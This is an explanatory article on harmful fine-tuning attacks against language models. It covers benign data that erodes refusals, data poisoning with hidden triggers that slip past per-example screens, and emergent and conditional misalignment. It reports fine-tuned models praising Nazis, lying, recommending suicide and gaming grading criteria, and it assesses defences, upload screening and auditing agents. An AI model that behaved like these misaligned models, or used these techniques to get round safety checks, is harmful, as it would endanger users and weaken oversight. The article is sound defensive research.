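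A customer could easily cause this safety loss by accident. Fine-tuning on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the attack success rate from 0 to 41.0%. The 100 problems with the lowest gradient scores raised it to only 19.4%, and mathematics accuracy was nearly as high, at 19.2% compared with 21.0% for the random problems. The activation measure ranked the safer problems in this dataset as the more dangerous ones.

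An attacker could also use one model's rankings to choose data for attacking another. The Alpaca records chosen with Llama 2 weakened safety more than random ones did in Llama 3 8B (57.0% against 25.9%) and Google's Gemma 7B (49.3% against 34.2%). Qi and colleagues had warned that attackers might look for such data, which contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to detect.

### Emergent misalignment

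In all this work, the harm consisted of answering requests that the model should have refused. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow task could lead to broad harmful behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. The assistant's code always contained a security flaw that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

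In the best-known result, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked these questions after seeing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The second result is especially informative because the target answers were the same as in the harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions,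 while providing it on request does not.

Emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary loss of refusals, in which a model helps users who ask for something harmful. An emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful to a user who is merely bored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts behaviour as emergent misalignment only if it falls outside the subject of the training data, and excludes bad answers that result from lost ability.

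The best evidence that a model can lack refusals without being emergently misaligned comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% for misalignment and gave some terrible answers in a few narrow areas, including recommending suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made both this model and the ordinary GPT-4o broadly misaligned, to about the same degree, so safety training gave no clear protection against this kind of fine-tuning.

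### Which models are affected

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and asked both to complete 240 neutral sentences. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the copy trained on insecure code scored below the other in two training runs.

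| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

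Only the top two models showed the effect in both runs. The gap for GPT-4o was 2.38. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that two more large models, GPT-4.1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, became less aligned after training on insecure code.

Model size seems to matter less with other training data. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Turner's team in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 of their models scored worse on alignment. That result may overstate how far the misalignment spread, since several of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which are close to what the models had just learned to be reckless about.

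Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, across eight models and 13 training datasets. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could behave badly in quite different ways.

### Disputed causes

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Training on bad advice strengthened a feature that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

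Their explanation is that a model's pretraining text contains many characters, some of them villains. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice makes such outputs more likely by strengthening a villain character, which also strengthens the villain's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced the influential ones to web documents about villainous characters and domination.

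*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject if training includes a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. Ordinary training tends to produce general misalignment instead, because that solution fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbances.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that the closer a test prompt lay to the centre of the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning, the more evil the model's answer was afterwards. The rank correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. The researchers reject the idea that the fine-tuned model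 switches to an evil persona. They also found that rewriting the training data in a different format, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, even though the content stayed the same.

The correlation is impressive but probably overstates the support for the theory a little. Li and colleagues reported results from the best layer of each model, although many other layers showed the same trend. For three of their four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer. The two accounts may also be compatible, since distance could predict where misbehaviour appears while persona features help to produce it. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets strengthened different features. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because each explanation rests on different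 models and training methods.

### Reversal, and what it can hide

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers have largely not explored whether a model can recover robustly, including after repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

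Stopping the training early can also help. In seven training runs that produced misalignment from insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was not measurably more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the runs, the model had already learned at least 90% of its task by that checkpoint. This did not work for the medical data, where alignment fell long before the model had learned the task. OpenAI's service did not give customers intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

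Dubiński and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can do well on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembles its training data, which they call conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added a system message telling the model to write its answer inside a Python template, which resembled the training data, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was 22.3% for a model whose data contained only 20% insecure code.

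Training on clean data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. After 10,000 ordinary examples, the rate with the Python template was only 0.41%. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the question included classroom wording like that in the training data, so the control was less harmless than it had seemed, at least for that model. GPT-4o gave only 0.3%.

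A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, in the hope that the model will link the behaviour to the request and behave normally without it. This reduced misalignment on standard questions, but the request could then trigger misalignment. In one experiment, even an instruction to be a direct and honest assistant brought some misalignment back.

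### When clean data strengthens the poison

In October 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al.) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al.) found that a batch of data that is almost harmless alone can become harmful when mixed with clean data.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers told one copy to reply only in German and asked it to continue 5,000 sequences of numbers for a user called Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these replies never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number sequences from a copy without the German instruction, written for users with other names or none. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0%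 of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Repeating the original 5,000 examples for the same number of training steps had no effect.

A simple statistical model suggests why. In the original data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can attribute the German habit to either. It favours the task, which takes up much more of the prompt, and the habit stays hidden because ordinary questions don't involve number sequences. The clean data shows the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the habit that appears when a chat prompt mentions Michael is

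$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively, and $q$ ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding as many unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

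German replies are harmless, so the team also tested for misalignment. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated grading criteria of small tasks, under an inoculation message that told it to. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under that message were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were poisoned and the rest were the model's own normal answers, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%. Under a normal system message, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

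This is a modest increase, and Clarke and colleagues reported each run at its worst point. In their language experiments, they used two small models and data they had built for the purpose, and they did not test whether a model still refused harmful requests. The effect also depends on the kind of clean data. Adding only general instructions to the German experiment produced no German. With enough poisoned examples, about 50,000 in one case, Google's Gemma 3 4B learned the habit without any clean data, which the statistical model cannot explain.

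Even so, the experiment shows a problem with checking training data one record or one batch at a time. Openly harmful examples are still a good reason to reject a dataset, but their absence is only weak evidence that training will be safe, because the damage also depends on the format of the answers and on the other data. Testing the finished model avoids part of this problem, provided the tests include prompts that resemble the training data.

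## How separate findings became a research field

The groups that reported the problem in autumn 2023 had no common name for it. Yang and colleagues called it shadow alignment, Bhardwaj and Poria called it unalignment, and others wrote about undoing safety training or removing RLHF protections. Over the following year, many researchers adopted the same name, the same description of the attacker and a standard experiment for testing defences. This made results easier to compare, but the standard experiment gives the attacker much less freedom than someone with a downloaded model has.

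### A name and a definition

The term "harmful fine-tuning attack" appeared in February 2024 in the title of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). The term soon spread. Another group posted a defence called Vaccine the same month and later added the term to its paper's title.

Rosati and colleagues distinguished harmful fine-tuning from backdoor attacks and jailbreaks by when each happens. A backdoor attack happens before the developer releases the model, and the attacker has to hide a trigger in it that nobody else will find. A jailbreak happens after release and changes only the prompt. Harmful fine-tuning also happens after release, but it changes the weights. It needs no concealment if the model is open-weight, though a customer of a hosted service may have to get the training data past a filter.

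The definition gives the attacker a budget of up to $T$ training steps. The attacker starts from the released weights, trains on harmful questions and answers, and keeps the most useful version. The definition also assumes that the attacker lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, because otherwise no safeguard in the released model would matter. A defence therefore only has to make the attack require more training than the budget allows.

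The team also looked for real cases on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. On 19 February 2024, a search for language models labelled "uncensored" returned 267 results, and "toxic" returned 43. These results are better evidence of demand than of harm, because many of the models were for fiction or role play, and the team found none trained specifically for fraud or other crimes. Some were also built from pretrained models, which had no safety training to remove.

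### Four conditions for a defence

The first of the four conditions that Rosati and colleagues set for a successful defence is resistance. Let $f$ measure how harmful a model's answers are, and let $\phi$ be the highest level the defender will accept. A defended model $M^*$ has strong resistance if

$$f\left(M^*_{\theta[t]}\right) \le \phi \quad \text{for every number of training steps } t$$

Weak resistance only requires the model to stay below the limit for longer than the attacker can afford to train. A defence that holds for 500 steps would stop someone with money for 200 but not someone with money for 1,000. The team suggests setting the limit, $\phi$, to the harmfulness of the original model before any attack. It also mentions an easier standard, under which the defended model only has to end up less harmful than an undefended one, but does not consider this a real defence.

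One defence that fails this condition is freezing the neurons that matter most for refusals. Researchers tried it in early 2024, and fine-tuning still removed the refusals. According to Huang and colleagues, these researchers suggested that training can build alternative pathways around the frozen neurons.

The second condition, stability, requires the defended model to be about as good at harmless tasks as the original, and no easier to jailbreak. Several defences train a model to assign low probability to harmful answers. Huang and colleagues warn from experience that badly chosen settings may make such a model reply to every prompt with the same word.

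The third condition, generalisation, requires a defence to work against data the defender has not seen, because the defender will rarely have the attacker's data. A defence built with toxic comments would fail this condition if it did nothing against an attacker who trained on questions about crime. Researchers can test this by leaving one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defender's data and using it for the attack.

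The last condition, trainability, requires the defended model to learn harmless tasks about as quickly as an undefended one. Rosati and colleagues made it optional, since a model that cannot learn anything new is still protected. But they expected that a defence that blocked harmless training would give people with innocent purposes a strong reason to undo it.

Their own demonstration failed this condition. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, then attacked it with 300 harmful examples over 75 training steps. On 80 other questions, its harmfulness score was 1.22 out of 5, the same as the original model's before any attack. But the defended model could no longer learn to turn sentences about video games into structured records. Its answers to harmful questions were also incoherent, so the low score reflected nonsense rather than refusals.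 Asked about clogging someone's toilet, it refused before the attack, gave no answer after 25 steps and produced disconnected words after 50.

The demonstration did not show much resistance either. Raising the learning rate from 0.00008 to 0.0001 was enough for the attack to succeed. The team presented the exercise as an example of how to test a defence, and advised others to try the full range of learning rates, from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it. They also recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

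### A survey and its categories

Huang and colleagues posted the first version of their survey in September 2024 and were still revising it in 2026. *ACM Computing Surveys* has accepted it. In their threat model, a customer uploads a dataset in which a share $p$ of the records, called the harmful ratio, is harmful and the rest are ordinary examples of some task. Setting $p=0$ covers accidental damage from harmless data. The provider may use its own harmful examples to design a defence, as long as they differ from the attacker's.

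The survey keeps two of Rosati's conditions, resistance and stability, but redefines stability to mean that a defence does not reduce the fine-tuned model's performance on the customer's task. This is closer to what Rosati's team called trainability. A hosted service can hardly treat it as optional, because customers are paying for that performance.

Tiansheng Huang, the first author, searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "fine-tuning attack" and "tampering attack" and chose 14 papers as seeds. He then looked for newer papers that cited the seeds and checked the reference lists of the papers he found. The team acknowledges that the keyword searches may have missed some work and that one person did all the collecting. Two of the seed papers presented the team's own defences.

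The survey's main tables list 23 attacks and 38 defences, with the date each first became available. The year printed for one attack, Flower, is wrong and should be 2025.

| Year | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 3 |
| 2024 | 7 | 28 |
| 2025 | 11 | 6 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1 |

The number of defences did jump in 2024, but the fall afterwards comes from how the team chose the entries. The team describes its defence table as selective, and the survey's bibliography lists more than a dozen other defences from 2025. Two of the three defences from 2023 are older than the October findings. One of them, LDIFS, was a method to stop image models from forgetting earlier skills, and the team included it because it could also help to preserve refusals.

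The survey sorts defences by when they act, which largely determines who can use them.

| Stage | What the defender changes | Who must control the training | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The text from which the model first learns | The original developer | 1 |
| Alignment | The safety training | The developer, before anyone else fine-tunes the model | 11 |
| Fine-tuning | The customer's data, training method or prompts | Whoever runs the customer's training, usually the host | 17 |
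| Post-fine-tuning | The finished model | Often nobody, but the defender must have the model before it goes into use | 9 |

The labels are not exact. Security Vectors and Panacea, for example, count as post-fine-tuning defences because they repair the model at the end, but both also require a step during the customer's training. Only defences in the first two stages, which account for 12 of the 38 entries, can help the maker of an open-weight model against a hostile user.

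Huang and colleagues concentrate on hosted services for two reasons. They think a developer has no clear responsibility for a model that someone else fine-tunes and runs, and they are sensibly pessimistic about stopping a user who can train for longer.

### The standard experiment

The usual way to test a defence follows the same threat model. In the survey's version, the researchers start with the pretrained Llama 2 7B and do the safety training themselves, because if they used Meta's Chat version, an unknown part of Meta's training might be responsible for a defence's success. They use LoRA to train the model for 50 passes through 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset that also includes harmful answers.

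In the second step, the researchers imitate a customer by fine-tuning the model on another 1,000 examples, most of them from an ordinary task. A common choice is SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. At $p=0.1$, the dataset has 900 film-review sentences and 100 harmful answers from BeaverTails, and the model sees each example 20 times. An alignment-stage defence changes the first step, a fine-tuning-stage defence changes the second, and a post-fine-tuning defence comes after both.

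Finally, the researchers measure the model's accuracy on film reviews and its harmful score, the attack success rate as judged by a moderation model. In the survey's check, the moderation model flagged 3.64% of harmless text and missed 7.71% of harmful text, so even a perfectly safe model would probably score a few per cent.

Without a defence, the harmful score rises substantially as $p$ increases, while accuracy on the film reviews hardly changes, so a customer who tested only that would notice nothing wrong. The team also found that the model became worse at predicting the safe answers from its safety training and better at predicting harmful answers it had never seen. Some defences try to prevent the first change, and others try to prevent the second.

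The experiment is a reasonable model of a customer whose data contains some harmful material, whether by accident or on purpose. Measuring accuracy also exposes a defence that works by stopping the model from learning. The experiment is cheap enough for a university group to run many times, which helps explain why it has lasted. In September 2026, *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) still used BeaverTails, 1,000 fine-tuning examples and SST-2, along with news classification and school mathematics. It tested newer models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5, and set $p$ at 0.5 in its main comparison.

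### What the experiment leaves out

The most serious weakness is the fixed learning rate. Huang and colleagues chose 0.00001 partly because the model learned the task well at that rate and partly because fine-tuning did not raise its harmful score much. They argue that a provider would prefer such a setting for the same reasons, which is fair for a hosted service. But someone with the weights can choose any rate, and a defence that works at a low rate may fail at a higher one, as happened in Rosati's demonstration. Entesari and Fazlyab used the same rate as Huang and colleagues two years later. In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* still repeated the requirement that a defence hold when the attacker controls the training settings.

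The low learning rate may also hide some accidental damage. In the survey's experiment, fine-tuning on GSM8K alone did not significantly raise the harmful score, but He et al. had found serious damage after training on only 100 GSM8K problems. They used a different version of the model, a different judge and full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, so the learning rate is only one possible reason for the different results.

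An attacker with the weights also has no reason to dilute harmful data with film reviews. The attacks of autumn 2023 mostly used harmful data alone ($p=1$), while tests of defences usually dilute it. The ratio is also a poor measure of how much harmful data a model is trained on. At $p=0.1$, a dataset of 1,000 records has 100 harmful examples, the number Yang and colleagues needed to break eight models, and one of 50,000 records has 5,000. Qi and colleagues' ten examples would be only 1% of the standard 1,000-record dataset.

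The BeaverTails dataset often supplies the safety training data, the attack data and the test questions. The individual examples differ, but the kinds of harm are the same, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a defence works against other kinds. Most defence papers also tested only plain attacks, which don't use disguised data or harmless examples chosen to do unusual damage. Some papers tested fine-tuning only on harmful data, and others only on harmless data. For these reasons, Huang and colleagues declined to say which type of defence works best against which type of attack.

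A single safety measurement taken after fine-tuning can mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety tests give less consistent results after fine-tuning. A final score also cannot show whether the safeguards failed after ten steps or a thousand, so *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, tracks the model throughout the attack.

### The first benchmarks

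By 2025, defences were multiplying faster than researchers could compare them. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) examined 24 recent defences and found that researchers had tested over 60% of them on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Huang and colleagues mention *SafeTuneBed* and a September 2024 paper by Rosati's group as two early attempts at a common benchmark. The paper by Rosati's group deals with attacks that reverse the preferences used in RLHF, a kind of training that the standard experiment does not cover.

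SafeTuneBed is a software toolkit that lets researchers combine any of its datasets, defences and measures without rewriting the rest of the experiment. It has seven fine-tuning tasks, including summarising conversations and writing database queries, and can mix in up to 30% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated it on Llama 2 7B Chat by comparing ordinary LoRA with two defences, Vaccine, which is applied during alignment, and Lisa, which is applied during fine-tuning.

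When 30% of the Alpaca data was harmful, the attack success rate was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% both with Vaccine and with no defence. But when none of the data was harmful, Lisa did worst, reaching 39% on one task, while the rates with Vaccine and with no defence stayed between 12% and 25%. These rates come from keyword matching, but a judge model's harmfulness scores showed the same reversal. A provider whose customers mostly upload clean data might therefore make its models less safe by adopting Lisa, and a test with only poisoned data would not reveal this.

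The toolkit made comparisons fairer but kept some old assumptions. Its demonstration used a single low learning rate and always mixed the harmful data with data from an ordinary task. A 2026 successor, *TamperBench*, systematically varies the training settings.

### Defences across the whole lifecycle

In May 2026, a broader survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), sorted attacks as well as defences into those before, during and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, an attacker might publish a tampered model that other people download and build on. Afterwards, an attacker might share a malicious LoRA file online. The survey also covers backdoors, which Rosati's definition had treated separately.

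The newer survey's categories do not quite match those in Huang's older survey. BackdoorAlign, which adds safety examples with a secret prefix to the customer's dataset, is a pre-tuning defence in the newer survey and a fine-tuning-stage defence in Huang's. Huang's label is more useful for deciding who can use the defence, because the provider has to insert those examples into the customer's training run.

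Li and colleagues also tested defences from one phase against attacks from another. They concluded that a defence designed for a single phase rarely works against attacks from the others, and that its success also depends on the model's architecture and previous safety training. This makes sense because most of the defences target a single mechanism. Vaccine, for example, prepares a model for the changes that gradient-based training makes to its internal activations, but an attacker who edits the weights directly makes a different kind of change.

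One of their experiments tested this case with BadEdit, an attack that edits a few of a model's layers so that the meaningless word "tq" makes the model choose a particular label. Applying Vaccine before the attack raised its success rate from 20.7% to 40.0% on film reviews with the smallest Llama model, but lowered it from 40.0% to 9.5% on news classification with a larger one.

These numbers are weak evidence. The models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the two Llama models often performed close to chance even without the trigger word. With Vaccine, the smallest model labelled 49.3% of film reviews correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The attack was also weak without any defence, and had a noticeable effect in only three of those six cases. The general conclusion is plausible, but it needs testing on larger models that can do the task.

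Both survey teams suggest combining defences from several stages, which is most practical for a company that trains, fine-tunes and serves its own model.

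## Hosted fine-tuning, data screening and OpenAI's withdrawal

Much of the research in 2024 was on hosted fine-tuning. Defending hosted models looked more feasible than defending downloaded ones, because the provider controls the data, the training and the finished model.

Hosted fine-tuning was also becoming common. Stanford HAI's January 2024 policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that let customers fine-tune their models or planned to. OpenAI later wrote that thousands of organisations had used its service to train hundreds of thousands of models.

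The brief connects this to a regulatory dispute over whether a model should count as high-risk if its guardrails stop it from following dangerous instructions. Some people argued that it should not, but their argument is much weaker if the company also sells customers a way to change the model. Stanford HAI called such features "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails.

Providers don't usually repeat the safety training after every customer's job, although that would be the most obvious repair. According to Huang and colleagues, safety datasets are so large that repeating the training for each customer would cost too much, and it might also undo some of what the customer paid for. Screening the data beforehand is cheap and doesn't interfere with the customer's training.

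### Screening uploads and testing the result

Huang and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and other large providers began filtering uploads after the first attacks. OpenAI had screened uploads from the start, so it probably just made its screening stricter.

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds anything above a set level of severity, the whole job fails. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and refuses to deploy it if too many of the answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they do not pay for a job that fails either check.

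OpenAI also tests models after fine-tuning. According to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the tests cover 13 categories, including advice on committing crimes, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that misses any of them. These tests can catch damage that no data screen would find, such as when a model stops refusing harmful requests after training on harmless examples.

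OpenAI's safety tests can also block harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that a model for planning data analyses had failed them. The customer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and that failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem.

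*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examined whether safety scores stay the same when something unimportant changes, such as the random seed. The scores were inconsistent across 150 checkpoints made from two base models and two datasets, so a model close to a threshold might pass or fail partly by luck.

### What a screen lets through

A moderation model labels each training example harmful or harmless. The BeaverTails model that Huang and colleagues use for grading misses 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 3.64% of harmless ones. At those rates, a provider that screened 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, and removed everything the model flagged would keep about 8 harmful examples and lose about 33 harmless ones.

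| | Uploaded | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Harmless | 900 | 33 | 867 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

In general, if the screen misses a share $m$ of the harmful examples and wrongly removes a share $w$ of the harmless ones, it changes the harmful ratio from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-w)}$$

Here the harmful share of the dataset falls from 10% to about 0.9%. The new share does not depend on the dataset's size, but the number of harmful examples left does. If 5,000 of 50,000 examples were harmful, about 386 of them would remain.

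Another drawback of screening is that it wrongly removes harmless examples. In the table, these make up about a quarter of what the screen removes. If only 1% of the upload were harmful, they would make up about four fifths. They may also include the examples a customer needs most, since a company that wants a model to recognise abusive comments has to upload abusive comments.

Rejecting whole jobs instead of single examples requires a much more accurate screen. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 examples. If all 50 were harmless and the errors were independent, the BeaverTails model would still flag at least one 84% of the time ($1 - 0.9636^{50}$). A provider that used this model to reject every upload with a flagged example would turn away most honest customers. The providers' own screens may well be better, and setting a minimum severity, as Microsoft does, should reduce false alarms.

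The eight surviving harmful examples may not be enough to undo a model's safety training. Ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, but those ten were the entire dataset. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on them, every update to the weights used all ten. If a provider trained on the 875 remaining examples in batches of ten, only about one batch in eleven would contain a harmful example, and the rest would train the model on the customer's task.

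Training settings also affect how much harm the remaining examples do. With 20 passes through the data, as in the standard experiment, the model would train on each harmful example 20 times, but a low learning rate would limit how much it changed each time. A moderation model is more likely to miss a mild or ambiguous example than a blatant one, so eight harmful examples left in by accident might do less harm than eight chosen at random, though someone trying to break the model would not choose mild ones.

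Diluting harmful examples with benign ones does not make a dataset safe, however. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested a dataset with only 1% adversarial examples and confirmed that training on it made a GPT model answer harmful requests. One per cent of a large dataset can be hundreds of examples, so this result does not show what eight examples would do. Clarke and colleagues found in 2026 that clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data.

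Better moderation models would lower both error rates. But Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (2025) that screening examples one at a time is not enough to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

### Looking at more than single examples

Screening is still useful because it stops customers who upload harmful material through carelessness, and it makes deliberate attacks slower and more expensive to prepare. Someone who downloads a model can retry unnoticed as often as they like, but a hosted customer has to make each attempt through an account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. How much this deters an attacker depends on how much they value the account and how easily they can get another.

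A provider can also judge a fine-tuning job as a whole. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tools to investigate a job before the customer receives the result. The agent could read training examples, get a summary of the full dataset, query the model from before and after training, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to the job, for instance by adding the system message from the training data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

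Adapting the tests mattered because many of the attacked models looked fairly safe on the ordinary benchmark. They misbehaved mainly when a request resembled their training data, as did the conditionally misaligned models that Dubiński and colleagues studied.

The team tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each job 20 times with each set of tools. Basic moderation of the data detected none of the attacks. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent flagged the job, at three false-alarm rates on the harmless jobs.

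| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, both models, ordinary benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, both models, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Egler and colleagues emphasise the 56.2% detection rate, but it depends on accepting a single false alarm. The five harmless jobs were each audited 20 times, so a 1% false alarm rate is one audit in 100. If the provider allowed no false alarms, detection with all the tools would fall to 6.2%. The simpler set of tools in the row above detected 45.3% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is the more convincing result.

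Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. The jobs classed as harmless included Alpaca, which weakens refusals, and insecure code written for teaching, which later made GPT-4.1 misbehave in certain contexts. The researchers attribute part of the error to the agent detecting real but unintended damage. A provider might want to know about such damage, but treating the customer as an attacker would be unfair.

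Even a 1% false alarm rate would flag many honest jobs on a large service. If customers submitted 100,000 jobs and 100 of them were attacks, an agent with the rates in the last row would flag about 56 attacks and 999 honest jobs. Human reviewers could probably handle a thousand cases, and a second audit would clear some of them, but automatically blocking every flagged job would mostly block honest customers. The agent would also miss 44 attacks, so the provider would still need to monitor how people use the models.

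### OpenAI winds down its service

In May 2026, OpenAI began closing the fine-tuning service used in many of these experiments. It set out the restrictions in three steps.

| Date | Who can no longer create fine-tuning jobs |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning before |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | All remaining customers |

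Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used in the first experiments, were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the resulting model for about a week.

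*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting has become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The quoted reasons do not include safety.

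They fit quite well with the uses that OpenAI advertised in 2023, since a good prompt can often get a more capable model to keep to a language, format or tone.

### What other providers still offer

Existing customers can still fine-tune some of OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In June 2026, Microsoft published a schedule under which they could keep training GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 would therefore run nine months longer on Microsoft's service than on OpenAI's.

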